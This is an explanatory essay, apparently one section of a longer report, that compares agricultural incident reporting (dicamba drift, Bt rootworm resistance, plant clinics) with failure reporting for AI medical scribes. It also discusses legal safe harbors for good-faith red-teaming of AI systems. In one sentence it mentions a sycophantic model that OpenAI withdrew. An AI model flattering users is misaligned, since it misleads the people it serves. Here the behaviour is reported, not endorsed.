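Some farmers take a sick plant to a plant clinic, where a trained person tries to identify the cause, sometimes with the help of a laboratory. In the United States, the National Plant Diagnostic Network links these clinics and laboratories, many of them at state universities. A specimen is better evidence than a description because a specialist can examine it without relying on the farmer's account.

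But clinics receive only the plants that somebody noticed, worried about and had time to bring in. A county with a popular clinic can appear to have more plant disease than a neighbour without one. If 40 farmers in a district bring in diseased beans, the clinic can diagnose those samples, but it can't tell from them how many other farmers have the same disease in their fields or how many have healthy crops.

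The soybean rust records also show that people who suspect a problem are often wrong. State laboratories received about 12,100 samples in 2005, about 9,500 from routine monitoring and 2,600 from people who suspected rust. Only 877 tested positive. Even if all 877 had come from people who suspected rust, about two-thirds of their suspicions would have been wrong.

The laboratories did not all use the same test, either. For 2,202 of the 2,605 suspected cases, they relied only on examining the leaf and its spores, by eye or under a microscope. Officials in 13 states said they used no other kind of test on suspected cases. This examination can miss rust in its early stages, when a genetic or chemical test might detect it. The network's standard procedures did not specify when a laboratory should run these additional tests. Two states with the same amount of rust could therefore report different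 numbers, and GAO recommended clearer guidance on both testing and reporting.

Diagnosis also needs its own budget. State laboratories spent about $465,800 on the 2005 samples and recovered about $14,600 of that in fees.

Anyone who pools AI reports will face the same difficulties. A false diagnosis in a patient's record might be the AI scribe's invention, the doctor's slip of the tongue or an error copied from an older record. Each database entry should state whether somebody has only read the complaint, compared the note with the recording, or reproduced the fault on the same version of the software. Otherwise a hospital that investigates thoroughly may appear to have more confirmed faults than one that doesn't investigate.

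### From complaints to action

Dai and colleagues define aggregated individual reporting as a scheme with three components. People who use an AI system or are affected by it report specific experiences. Someone combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves. Whoever runs the scheme then acts on certain patterns. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme for AI in mainstream use that has all three.

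Many AI reporting schemes don't set thresholds for action in advance. A hospital might decide, for example, that three confirmed errors in the doses of one drug will trigger an audit of 400 notes, and that it will stop using its AI scribe for prescriptions if the audit finds a failure rate above 2 per cent. A manager would then find it much harder to explain away each report as a one-off.

According to Dai and colleagues, the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a government agency or charity could run such a scheme. A developer can match reports to changes it has made in the product, but it may define the problem too narrowly. Outside bodies can apply legal or political pressure, though they may run out of money, and some of their projects have disappeared.

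Two American reporting systems outside AI show how pooling reports helps. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System collects reports of health problems after vaccination. Officials look for a problem reported unusually often after a particular vaccine, then investigate. They don't treat any single report as proof that a vaccine caused harm. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis showed that the increased risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have found this sooner by breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start.

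The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, passes each complaint about a bank or lender to the company, which has to respond. This can be very useful to the person complaining. Academics who pooled the complaints have found troubling patterns, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted. That may understate the complaints' influence, since the bureau has long said that they help it decide which companies to examine. The comparison shows what each system was built to do more convincingly than what each achieved.

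Vaccine officials can partly correct for differences in reporting rates by comparing shares of reports instead of totals. Suppose one group of clinics sends 40 reports about its AI scribe, 12 of them about drug doses, and another sends 160, 16 of them about doses. The second group sends more dose reports, but they make up 10 per cent of its total, compared with 30 per cent in the first. If staff within each group are equally willing to report every kind of fault, their overall willingness to report doesn't affect these shares, and the first group has the more unusual pattern. The method fails if staff in one group have just been told to look out for dose errors.

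Pooled data can also persuade people who would dismiss a single story. The FairFare project collected pay data from ride-hailing drivers, and Dai and colleagues credit its statistics with helping drivers organise and directly affecting legislation. Mozilla's pooled data on YouTube recommendations that viewers regretted had a less certain effect. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study.

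### How bad does a note have to be?

Random sampling removes the bias in who reports, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a failure. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026), an audit of AI scribes, shows how much depends on this decision. The team gave 142 consultations to three commercial scribes and got 565 notes. None of the consultations involved a real patient. Most were recordings or transcripts from existing research collections, and the team wrote another 40.

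An AI model searched every note and flagged 13,678 possible errors, 5,898 of which it rated important enough to examine. Two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, then checked each of those 5,898 against the transcript, with instructions to reject it if there was any defensible reason to. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 errors, and 31.3 per cent of the notes contained at least one of them.

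Some of the errors were alarming. A doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded half that dose. Two of the scribes described physical examinations even though the consultations were by telephone. When a patient's name was inaudible in a recording, one scribe inserted "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

Fox and colleagues then took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, and compared four ways of judging them:

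| Judge and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to break ties | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, told to keep anything worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes therefore had a failure rate of 28 or 97 per cent, depending on the standard. The first and last rows use the same model and evidence and differ only in the instruction. In the first, the model was told to look for a reason to reject each error, and in the last, to ask whether a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected, however minor.

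Two clinicians, working separately, upheld 32 of the 33 errors they saw from the final list. They also upheld all 13 of the errors they saw that the models had rejected, which suggests that the strict standard misses many genuine errors. But the clinicians agreed with 45 of the 46 items they saw, and people asked to check a suspected error may tend to accept it, so their review doesn't settle the matter.

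Changing the standard can even change which product looks worse. Two of the scribes swapped places under the lenient instruction, and Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly because the scribes had received the consultations in different forms. The researchers also point out that a scribe with access to patients' records might not invent names or dates. Excluding those errors lowers the overall figure from 31.3 to 24.8 per cent. The lead author works at Composo, which sells AI evaluation, so he has a commercial interest in showing that evaluation is difficult. But the team released its prompts and all 618 findings, so others can rerun the audit.

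The standard also affects estimates of the reporting rate. Doctors at UCSF made safety-related comments on fewer than 1 per cent of consultations. If their scribe failed as often as those in Fox's sample, they reported almost 3 per cent of the faulty notes by the strict standard but less than 1 per cent by the lenient one.

Mistaken judgements also mean that an audit needs more sessions. In the earlier example, the two groups of clinics had failure rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent. If the auditor catches every real failure but also wrongly fails 2 per cent of the good notes, the measured rates will be about 3 and 2.5 per cent, and most of the notes marked as failures will be fine. Telling the groups apart would then take about 17,400 sessions per group instead of 4,700. An auditor looking for rare failures should therefore have a second person confirm each one, and should write down what counts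 as a failure before seeing which group a note comes from.

### When are reports enough?

| Question | Are reports enough? | What else is needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Can this failure happen? | Yes, if someone confirms one case | Evidence from the session and the software version |
| Has something suddenly gone wrong? | Often, if the usual people report much more than usual | A check that the reporting process hasn't changed |
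| How often does it fail? | No | A random sample and a fixed standard |
| Does it fail more in small clinics than in large ones? | Only if the gap is too big for reporting rates to explain | Random samples from both |
| Which of three products is best? | No | A blind comparison on the same tasks |
| Did the repair work? | Not from a fall in complaints alone | The same audit before and after |
| Is it safe where nobody complains? | No | Scheduled inspections |

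Reports are most valuable for rare failures, which random samples usually miss. Suppose a fault affects one session in 10,000. Checking 300 random notes gives only a 3 per cent chance of seeing it each week. But if the software handles a million sessions a week, the fault occurs about 100 times, and even a 5 per cent reporting rate would produce five reports. One good description could be enough for an engineer to find the cause.

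Sampling works better than relying on user reports for common failures, particularly when users have stopped noticing them or have learned to correct them without reporting them. Extension specialists who estimate herbicide damage face a similar problem because many affected farmers never file a complaint.

The two methods work best in sequence. UCSF's sleep specialist, for example, gave the hospital good reason to suspect that its AI scribe was worse at sleep medicine, but no way to be sure. The hospital could draw about 430 notes at random from sleep consultations and another 430 from other specialties, and have reviewers check them against the recordings by the same written standard. That would be enough to distinguish a failure rate of 10 per cent from one of 5 per cent. If the sleep notes did fail more often, the developer could no longer attribute the complaints to one doctor's unusually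 strict standards.

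## What happens when reports from the field threaten a product?

A hospital that reports its AI scribe is weak on sleep medicine is asking the developer for a repair, and most developers can accept that. Companies find it harder to accept reports suggesting that nobody can safely use a product as marketed. American farming has had a dispute of this kind since 2016, over the weedkiller dicamba. Reports of damage quickly reached the manufacturer, regulators and scientists, but they disagreed about how much damage there was and who had caused it.

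Farmers have used dicamba since the 1960s. It kills broadleaf plants, including many weeds but also soybeans, tomatoes, grapes and oaks. Wind can carry droplets off the field during spraying, which a careful operator can mostly prevent. Dicamba can also turn to vapour hours or days later, especially in hot weather, a process called volatilization. Farmers therefore used it mainly in late winter and early spring, before there were crops nearby to damage.

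Farmers wanted to spray dicamba in summer because glyphosate, the weedkiller sold as Roundup, no longer killed some weeds. One of these, Palmer amaranth, can grow three inches a day and ruin a whole field, according to the federal pesticide regulator, the EPA (2026). Cotton growers in the South told the agency that their other tools hardly worked against it. DTN's *Court Vacates Dicamba Registrations* (2024) cites court documents that put the cost of resistant weeds to American agriculture at more than $2 billion. Farmers did need a way to control these weeds, although in 2018 the EPA did not find enough evidence that dicamba prevented yield losses better than other methods.

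### Seed in 2016, weedkiller in 2017

Monsanto bred soybeans and cotton that tolerate the weedkiller dicamba, so that farmers could spray it over the growing crop. It also developed XtendiMax, a less volatile version of dicamba. The Department of Agriculture cleared the seeds in 2015, while the EPA was still reviewing the weedkiller. Reuters (2017) reported that Monsanto had by then bred the new trait into its entire stock of soybeans, so waiting for the EPA would have meant selling none in the United States in 2016. Monsanto sold the seed, and the EPA took another 11 months to finish its review.

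Farmers who had planted the new crop could hire people to pull weeds, use glyphosate, or illegally spray an older version of dicamba. Illegal spraying damaged 42,000 acres of crops in Missouri alone that year. Monsanto's lawyers argued that this misuse was not foreseeable. But scientists at Ohio State University had warned of it in October 2011, at a conference that three Monsanto employees attended. One of the scientists acted it out, playing a farmer who digs out an old container of dicamba to spray on his new crop.

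A second warning came in July 2015, when Arkansas regulators discussed damage linked to Monsanto's new cotton seed. A Monsanto lobbyist was at the meeting and a Monsanto salesman was a member of the regulators' board, so farmers' complaints had a direct route to the company. Monsanto later called the 2015 cases "extremely isolated", and acting on them would have cost it a year of soybean sales.

### Samples that nobody could test for vapour

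University scientists usually test a new weedkiller before it goes on sale. According to Reuters' *How Herbicide Dicamba Was Approved Without Independent Testing* (2017), Monsanto gave samples of XtendiMax to scientists at three universities, under contracts that forbade them to test its volatility. Jason Norsworthy of the University of Arkansas said he knew of no earlier herbicide with such strict limits on testing.

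Monsanto's head of strategy, Scott Partridge, said the tests were unnecessary because the company believed XtendiMax was less volatile than a version that researchers had already found safe to use. He added that good data would take a long time and growers needed the product. But according to a legislative committee's summary, a Monsanto agronomist had told Arkansas regulators in August 2016 that the company feared the test results might jeopardise federal approval.

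The EPA relied on Monsanto's own trials, including one on 3.4 acres in Georgia and another on 9.6 acres in Texas, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *National Family Farm Coalition v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020). The agency concluded that the label restrictions should eliminate any exposure outside the sprayed field. Trials this small could not show what would happen when farmers across a county sprayed in the same hot week.

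Monsanto's competitor BASF let Norsworthy test its new version of dicamba, Engenia, and he found it less volatile than older ones. Arkansas approved Engenia and refused XtendiMax, while the other 33 states where the companies sold them approved both. Arkansas then received 986 complaints of dicamba damage in 2017. Investigators considered several causes, including illegal use of XtendiMax and problems with Engenia itself. Independent tests were not enough to prevent the damage, since a product can be better than older versions and still do a lot of harm when many people use it. Reuters found no evidence that testing XtendiMax would have changed the outcome.

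### Kevin Bradley's two maps

In 2017 farmers planted about 27 million acres of dicamba-tolerant crops. Bob Scott, a weed scientist at the University of Arkansas, told NPR in a report carried by WGBH that by early June he was getting three or four calls a day about damage, sometimes eight or 12. The companies kept telling Kevin Bradley, his counterpart at the University of Missouri, that mistakes always happen with a new technology and that the problem wasn't big nationally. Bradley compiled a national figure because nobody had one.

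Bradley asked state agriculture departments how many official investigations of dicamba damage they had open, and mapped the answers. Because many farmers never complain to the state, he also asked extension weed scientists to estimate how many acres of soybeans dicamba had injured in their states, and put those estimates on a second map. The scientists based their estimates on field visits, reports from county extension agents, messages from farmers, and conversations with retailers and spraying contractors they trusted. Bradley left a state blank if it didn't answer.

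In Missouri, the 134 complaints the state had received by 6 July covered 59,862 acres of soybeans. The next day, extension staff estimated the figure at 203,045 acres, more than three times as much (Bradley 2017, *Dicamba Injury Forum*). Nationally, the count rose from 1,411 investigations and about 2.5 million acres in mid-July to 2,708 investigations and about 3.6 million acres, or about 4 per cent of the country's soybeans, by 15 October, when Bradley (2017) published what he hoped was the final count.

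The acreage figures were informed guesses. Many of Missouri's county estimates were round numbers, such as 25,000 acres, and scientists who already thought the product was dangerous may have guessed high. The estimates also covered visible injury rather than lost harvest, and industry representatives told Bradley that the injury was cosmetic.

But complaints about drift from any weedkiller rose sharply in 16 states, from slightly below 1,000 a year between 2013 and 2015 to more than 3,000 in 2017. Monsanto suggested that publicity had led farmers to notice and report damage that had been there for years. Publicity can make complaint counts misleading in this way, but the Ninth Circuit found no evidence that it had done so here, and the cupped leaves that dicamba causes are easy to recognise.

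Bradley could do this without Monsanto's permission because extension staff already worked in the affected counties and farmers already called them. He could not work out how often spraying caused damage, since only the companies knew how much they had sold. He asked them for their sales figures and the complaints they had received. Anyone estimating how often an AI scribe fails would similarly need the developer or hospital to disclose how many notes it had written.

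### Was it the farmers' fault?

Monsanto said the main problem was that people were still learning to spray the product properly. Partridge told NPR that the company had checked more than a thousand cases of damage, and that in 88 per cent of them the person spraying had not followed the label. They had sprayed too close to other fields, used the wrong nozzles or not cleaned their equipment. He said education could fix all of these mistakes.

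The 88 per cent figure means little without the same figure for farmers whose spraying did no damage. If 88 per cent of them had also broken a rule on the label, the figures would not be evidence that breaking the rules caused the damage.

Breaking a rule was certainly easy. Two Purdue University specialists calculated that, near one research station in Indiana, wind and temperature inversions left only 47 hours of legal spraying time in June 2018. (In an inversion, warm air traps cooler air near the ground, and dicamba can drift a long way.) A Kentucky farmer told the EPA about a field of tolerant soybeans that nobody could legally spray, because sensitive crops surrounded it and the label prohibited spraying both when the wind blew towards them and when there was no wind. But when an Illinois trade association surveyed commercial applicators in 2018, about two-thirds said they had been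 able to follow the label, though they may have been reluctant to admit otherwise.

One Missouri retailer's records show the opposite pattern from Monsanto's. Bradley's *Assessment of Formulation Use* reports that the retailer sprayed approved dicamba products 330 times for customers. The chemical stayed on target in 275 cases and moved in the other 55. The retailer found a breach of the label in only 11 of those 55, and the other 44 were unexplained. Even if all 275 on-target jobs followed the label, dicamba moved off target in about one in seven of the jobs that complied with it. But these records come from a single retailer, which had as much reason to clear its own staff as Monsanto had to blame them.

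AI developers can blame failures on user error in the same way. Suppose a developer's instructions tell doctors to check every AI note carefully before signing it. Whenever a wrong dose stays in a patient's record, the developer can truthfully say the doctor did not follow the instructions. To find out whether the instructions are realistic, a hospital would have to measure how long a proper check takes and how carefully doctors checked the notes that turned out to be fine.

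### Trays of soil in a soybean field

The weed scientists accepted that careless spraying had caused some of the damage. But windblown droplets usually cause injury that fades with distance, and the scientists were seeing hundred-acre fields with cupped leaves from one end to the other, which looked more like vapour damage.

Scott and his colleagues tested this at a research station near Lonoke, Arkansas. They sprayed trays of soil with dicamba products far from the soybeans, then left the trays between the soybean rows for 48 hours under open-ended plastic tunnels. The nearby plants curled and stopped growing properly. Nobody had sprayed the plants, so nozzles, wind speed and dirty tanks could not have caused the damage.

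Bradley did a similar test, moving potted soybeans into treated areas at set times after spraying. In his preliminary results, plants moved in one to three days after an XtendiMax application had 18 per cent visible injury three weeks later, compared with 22 per cent for Banvel, an older product. Iowa State University Extension reported in August 2017 that data from three universities showed less vapour from the new products than from the old ones, but still enough to be a concern in hot weather.

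These experiments showed that vapour could injure soybeans, but not that it had caused most of the damage on farms. The plastic tunnels may have trapped more vapour than an open field would. Residue from a badly rinsed tank could also have caused damage, because soybeans are extremely sensitive. Research by Bradley, cited by the University of Illinois site farmdoc, found symptoms at one part in 20,000 of the normal dose.

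The 2018 season provided another kind of test. The EPA now required special training and stricter limits on wind speed everywhere, and some states added rules of their own. The Ninth Circuit's ruling gives the number of complaints before and after:

| State | Extra state rule in 2018 | Complaints in 2017 | Complaints in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | No spraying over crops after 20 June, or above 85°F | 250 | 29 |
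| Arkansas | No spraying over crops from 16 April to 31 October | 986 | 200 |
| Illinois | None | 245 | 330 |

If poor training had been the main problem, complaints should have fallen in Illinois too. The comparison is rough, because the national area of tolerant crops doubled that year and complaints per sprayed acre may have fallen even in Illinois. Still, the figures suggest that restricting when people spray works better than telling them to be careful. They can't show how much of the damage came from vapour, because a ban on late spraying prevents drifting droplets too.

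### Calls to Bradley's supervisors

Bradley told NPR that Monsanto executives had repeatedly called his supervisors. He didn't know exactly what the executives had said, but was fairly sure they were unhappy with his statements. Partridge denied that the company was attacking Bradley. Fortune (2017) reported that Bradley skipped a Monsanto meeting on dicamba in September 2017 because he believed the company was unwilling to discuss volatilization.

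When Arkansas regulators proposed a ban on dicamba for the next growing season, Monsanto sued them. The company also asked the regulators to disregard Norsworthy's evidence because he had recommended a rival's product to farmers. Asking about a scientist's interests is reasonable, but other scientists could repeat his experiments, and several were getting similar results.

Bradley found it harder when people he had known for years in Missouri farming told him his work was bad for the state's agriculture. Farmers who reported damage had similar worries, because a complaint to the state was usually about a neighbour. In 2016 an Arkansas farmer was shot dead in an argument over dicamba.

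The national count became less complete in 2018. Bradley (2018) wrote that some states were unwilling to provide information. His July estimate of 1.1 million injured acres covered 18 of the 34 states where farmers could spray dicamba over crops, so it is hard to compare with the 2.5 million acres of a year earlier. State agriculture departments were also handling two to three times as many investigations as before, usually without extra staff or money. A count like Bradley's depends on voluntary cooperation, so it can become much less useful even if no one proves it wrong.

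Sales figures were misleading too, because most of the people dicamba harmed had not bought it. Their easiest protection was to buy Monsanto's seed, so damage to neighbours' crops could increase sales. Larry Steckel, a weed scientist at the University of Tennessee, wrote in 2018 that many growers had abandoned other soybeans after repeated injuries. Similarly, hospitals buy AI scribes, and a patient whose record contains a false diagnosis can't cancel the contract, so a developer that judges its product by renewals may never notice the harm to that patient.

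### Four approvals and two court defeats

In 2016 the EPA had approved the new products for only two years, instead of the usual 20, in case drift became a problem. The approvals would expire unless the agency found that damage was not occurring at "unacceptable frequencies or levels". The condition didn't include a number, so the EPA and the companies could argue afterwards about what was unacceptable. In July 2017 Bradley asked an audience, "What's your threshold for action?"

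The EPA renewed the approvals in October 2018 and wrote that complaints might overstate or understate the damage. The only source it cited for overstatement was a paper by Monsanto, which had evaluated 450 calls about damage that year and found only eight in which vapour was a possible cause. Monsanto mainly blamed older dicamba products sprayed on nearby cornfields, but there was no sign that it had asked the corn growers what they had used.

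Much more evidence indicated that complaints understated the damage. Most of Iowa State's field agronomists reported that farmers had contacted the state in fewer than a quarter of cases, and an Indiana official put the share at one in ten. In June 2020 the Ninth Circuit struck down the approvals. It accepted that dicamba helped farmers control resistant weeds, but held that the EPA had understated the damage and ignored how difficult the label was to follow. The EPA's inspector general later found that politics had influenced the 2018 decision and that senior managers had changed scientists' analyses without documenting why.

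The agency approved dicamba again in October 2020, with new restrictions. After the 2021 season, EPA (2021) reported about 3,500 incidents and more than a million acres of allegedly damaged soybeans, and acknowledged that the restrictions had made little difference. It had estimated in 2020 that people reported only one incident in 25. At that rate, 3,500 reports would represent 87,500 incidents, though some may have been duplicates. The EPA said the legal process would probably prevent it from fully introducing new measures before the 2022 season, whereas OpenAI had taken about five days to withdraw its sycophantic model.

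The second court defeat, in February 2024, was about procedure, so it did not settle whether dicamba's damage outweighed its benefits. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona cancelled the 2020 approvals because the EPA had not given the public proper notice and a chance to comment. *Dicamba Availability in Question After Court Vacates EPA Registrations* (Neeley, 2024) reports that the court accepted that spraying dicamba over crops had substantial benefits.

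On 6 February 2026 the EPA approved three dicamba products for two more growing seasons. Farmers may now spray at most one pound per acre a year, half the previous limit, and must use twice as much vapour-reducing additive. They may not spray if the forecast is 95°F or more, and between 85 and 95°F they may treat only half of their remaining acres of dicamba-tolerant crops in a county on one day. But *EPA Green Lights OTT Dicamba Again* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that the EPA also dropped the dates after which farmers had to stop spraying. Arkansas kept its own cutoff of 30 June (Arkansas Department of Agriculture, 2026), which Minnesota's experience in 2018 suggests was sensible.

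The EPA says it will examine incident reports before approving dicamba again, and will change or revoke the approvals if the risks prove too great. Its announcement again gives no threshold. The National Agricultural Law Center (2026) reports that the groups that won in 2020 and 2024 have already sued, but the approvals could expire before a court decides the case, as the 2016 approvals did. The Center for Biological Diversity, one of those groups, says in *Trump Administration Sued for Records Detailing Role of Former Industry Lobbyists* (2026) that a former soybean lobbyist who joined the EPA in 2025 reviewed drafts of the agency's dicamba assessments. The Center sued for more of the records in September.

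Reporting damage can still bring no result. In July 2026, after years of complaints to the state, the manager of an Illinois vegetable farm was inspecting tomatoes damaged by the herbicide dicamba. Dicamba vapour can travel for miles, but the manager told IPM Newsroom, in *Pesticides can drift for miles, injuring plants. That can hurt farmers’ bottom-line* (2026), that the state could hold someone accountable only if their land was next to his.

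### Seed contracts in 2009

Monsanto's limits on testing XtendiMax were unusual for a weedkiller, but seed companies had restricted research for years. Buyers of genetically modified seed had to sign agreements that prohibited research on it without the company's permission. In February 2009, 26 university specialists in corn insects protested to the EPA that "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions". They kept their names out of the public record because they feared the companies would cut off their access to seed.

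Representatives of the companies and the scientists met that year, and the American Seed Trade Association then published principles for research on seed already on sale. Companies began signing general agreements with universities, so that a scientist could compare varieties or study insect resistance without asking permission for each experiment. This was an improvement, but it relied on the companies' consent and did not cover products awaiting approval, so it would not have helped Norsworthy test XtendiMax in time. Scientists did many of the important dicamba experiments in the summer of 2017, when farmers were already spraying millions of acres.

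### Permission to test an AI system

Anyone with an account can try to make a chatbot fail, so outsiders can test AI products more easily than they could test XtendiMax. But developers' terms of service often forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, which a tester may have to do to find out whether the safeguards work. The developer can close the tester's account or, in principle, sue. Some developers give selected researchers special access, but they then choose who tests their products, much as Monsanto chose what scientists could do with its samples.

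Longpre, who later led the work on FLARE-AI, proposed two protections with other researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Developers would promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. They would also protect those people's accounts from suspension, for example by letting an independent body decide who qualifies. Researchers need both protections, because someone whose account is suspended can't repeat an experiment even if nobody sues.

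The main objection is that a criminal trying to misuse a model can claim to be a researcher. Developers can't easily tell the two apart from a conversation alone. Advance registration would help, but it would suit university teams better than a nurse who stumbles on a problem and wants to see whether it happens again.

Protection in the United States is strongest for security research. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer-crime law for testing security in good faith. It is less clear whether this policy covers someone who tests a model for bias or wrong drug doses, and it doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account.

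In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms, published a standard promise called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models also promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who follow certain rules. Both commitments are voluntary, so they protect a tester only if the developer has signed up.

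Without waiting for a law, a hospital could script 50 consultations, specifying every drug and dose, have staff act them out, and compare the scribe's notes with the scripts. Because no doctor would edit the notes, this would separate the product's faults from the users', as the trays of soil did. Before buying the scribe, the hospital should make sure that the contract lets it run such tests and publish the results. If the developer refuses, the hospital can turn the product down, as Arkansas did with XtendiMax.

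## Can regulators rely on developers to pass reports on?

A hospital that finds a serious fault in its AI scribe can reject the product, but it can't make the developer warn other hospitals. A regulator may be able to, if it learns of the fault, either directly from users and independent scientists or through a developer that the law requires to pass on customers' reports. In American farming, companies pass on many reports of pesticides harming people and crops. They did much worse when the evidence suggested that their own genetically modified corn had stopped working.

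### What pesticide companies must report

After the EPA approves a pesticide, section 6(a)(2) of the federal pesticide law, FIFRA, requires the company that makes it to submit any new factual information about its "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", which includes effects on people. EPA (1997) explained that companies may learn important things that the agency didn't anticipate and won't find out about unless the companies report them.

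Companies have a broad duty to report alleged poisonings. eCFR's *Reporting Requirements for Risk/Benefit Information* requires a company to report a case if it has heard that someone may have been exposed and fell ill, and if it knows or could find out the place, the product and a person to contact. It must report the case even if it doesn't believe the allegation. It may leave out a case if it knows facts that clearly rule out the harm or the exposure, but not just because the user ignored the label. The company counts as knowing about a case as soon as an employee involved in testing or selling the product does, so a complaint to a sales representative is enough.

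The deadlines depend on how bad the alleged harm is:

| Alleged harm | What the company does | Longest wait before the EPA hears |
|---|---|---|
| A person's death | Reports the case | 15 days |
| Illness that would usually need treatment, or damage to over 45% of the exposed plants' acreage | Collects cases for 30 days, then has 30 days to send them | About 60 days |
| Minor symptoms, or less extensive plant damage | Collects cases for 90 days, then has 60 days to send them | About 150 days |

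For the mildest cases, the company sends only a count for each product and type of harm. That saves everyone work, but the EPA couldn't tell from a count whether, for example, the damage happened mostly in hot weather. A wait of 150 days can also be longer than the growing season.

EPA narrowed companies' reporting duty to limit how much "less meaningful information" it would receive. According to its *Adverse Effects Reporting*, in 1998 it dropped the requirement to report incidents that had not yet done harm but might later. Companies must still report some other warning signs, such as a pesticide drifting further than expected.

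Anyone can also email the EPA directly about a pesticide incident, giving the product, place, date and what happened. But most reports come from manufacturers, state agencies, poison centres and a national pesticide advice service. Several of these sources are independent of the manufacturer, so the EPA has some chance of noticing when a company reports too little.

The rules on resistant pests are much narrower. A company has to report resistance only once there is evidence to substantiate it, such as a controlled test in which the suspect insects survived significantly better than ordinary ones. It must report a single allegation of poisoning, but without such evidence it would not have to report a hundred farmers' complaints about resistant insects.

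### Damaged corn in Iowa

The larvae of the western corn rootworm, a beetle, eat the roots of corn. Since 2003 seed companies have sold corn that makes its own toxin against them, using a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt. Bt crops have benefited farmers and greatly reduced the use of sprayed insecticides. But insects that survive the toxin can pass on their resistance. The EPA therefore made the companies responsible for getting farmers to plant some ordinary corn too, so that resistant beetles would mostly mate with susceptible ones. It also required the companies to monitor resistance, partly by investigating unexpected damage that farmers, extension agents and others reported.

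In 2009 several Iowa farmers contacted Iowa State University's extension service about Bt corn that was leaning over, with badly eaten roots. For *Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* (2011), Gassmann, Petzold-Maxwell and colleagues collected beetles from four problem fields, one of them on a university farm, and from five fields without unexpected damage to Bt corn. They kept the beetles' eggs cold for at least five months to imitate winter, put the newly hatched larvae on potted corn plants, and counted the survivors after 17 days.

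Larvae from the problem fields survived at three times the rate of larvae from the other fields on corn with a Bt toxin called Cry3Bb1. The two groups survived equally poorly on corn with a different Bt toxin. The problem fields had all grown Cry3Bb1 corn for at least three years in a row, so the insects had very probably adapted to that particular toxin.

Nine fields are a small sample, and they don't show how common resistance was in Iowa. One comparison field had grown Cry3Bb1 corn for four years without obvious damage, yet 32 per cent of its larvae survived the toxin, after adjusting for deaths on ordinary corn. The average survival rate was 52 per cent for the problem fields and 17 per cent for the comparison fields. One field proves little, but resistance may have been building up there before the farmer had any obvious damage to report.

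### What the companies told the EPA

The companies' monitoring records showed possible increases in resistance from 2009, according to *Is This Sustainable Agriculture?* (Gurian-Sherman, 2011), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. In at least one case, Monsanto, which sold the Cry3Bb1 corn, appeared not to have done the necessary follow-up tests. Farmers had also complained to Monsanto, and a document listed by NIMSS shows that by October 2011 the EPA was reviewing the company's reports of unexpected damage.

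But the companies did not report the resistance in Iowa. *EPA Needs Better Data, Plans and Tools to Manage Insect Resistance* (2016), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General, found that the companies had denied the researchers' results. One person told the auditors that they had called a company about something unusual in a field and that the company was not interested. According to EPA (2016), the agency learned of reports of resistant rootworms in 2011, the year Gassmann and colleagues published their paper and two years after the farmers had contacted extension.

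The independent route was slow too. Rootworms produce only one generation a year, so a proper test takes months, and the researchers then had to write and publish a paper. If the extension service had told the EPA about the damaged fields in autumn 2009, the agency would have known where to look almost two years earlier, though it would not yet have known whether the insects were resistant.

The companies' annual sampling was a poor way to find the first resistant insects. The companies tested only 12 to 15 rootworm populations a year, mostly from Illinois, Iowa and Nebraska. If one cornfield in a hundred had resistant rootworms, 15 randomly chosen fields would have only a 14 per cent chance of including an affected field. EPA scientists wrote in 2011 that Monsanto's programme was "likely to miss early resistance events", as No-Till Farmer reported. The FIFRA Scientific Advisory Panel, a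 group of outside scientists, agreed in *A Set of Scientific Issues Being Considered by the Environmental Protection Agency* (2014). It recommended searching near fields where Bt corn had already failed, and in places where farmers grew the same kind of Bt corn year after year.

Confirmed resistance would also cost the company money, because it would have to stop selling similar Bt corn in the affected area. The company did not agree that the Iowa insects were resistant, so it opposed drawing up a plan to contain them. By the time it conceded, the growing season was over. The usual laboratory test made resistance easier to dispute, because so many rootworms died on the artificial diet that the results were often inconclusive.

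In a 2012 statement carried by Agri Marketing, Monsanto described a programme of advice for farmers who had reported damage the year before. It issued the statement after an Illinois entomologist had confirmed resistance in two more rootworm populations, and said it had no data with which to comment on his research. A company can evidently help farmers who report damage while still disputing what their reports mean.

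Rootworms later developed resistance to every Bt toxin available against them, according to *Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm*, a 2021 review. Earlier reporting might have slowed this, but nobody can say by how much, because these insects had already adapted to conventional insecticides and crop rotation.

### Why the EPA didn't want farmers' calls

The inspector general recommended in 2016 that farmers and researchers be able to report resistance directly to the EPA, perhaps through a hotline. The agency thought farmers' reports would be of little use because they would be piecemeal and anecdotal, the damage might have another cause, and the EPA lacked the staff and money to collect and test insects. Seed companies, by contrast, had contracts with the farmers and people who could inspect their fields. The EPA also pointed out that it held monthly calls with university entomologists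 during the growing season, so independent scientists could already raise concerns.

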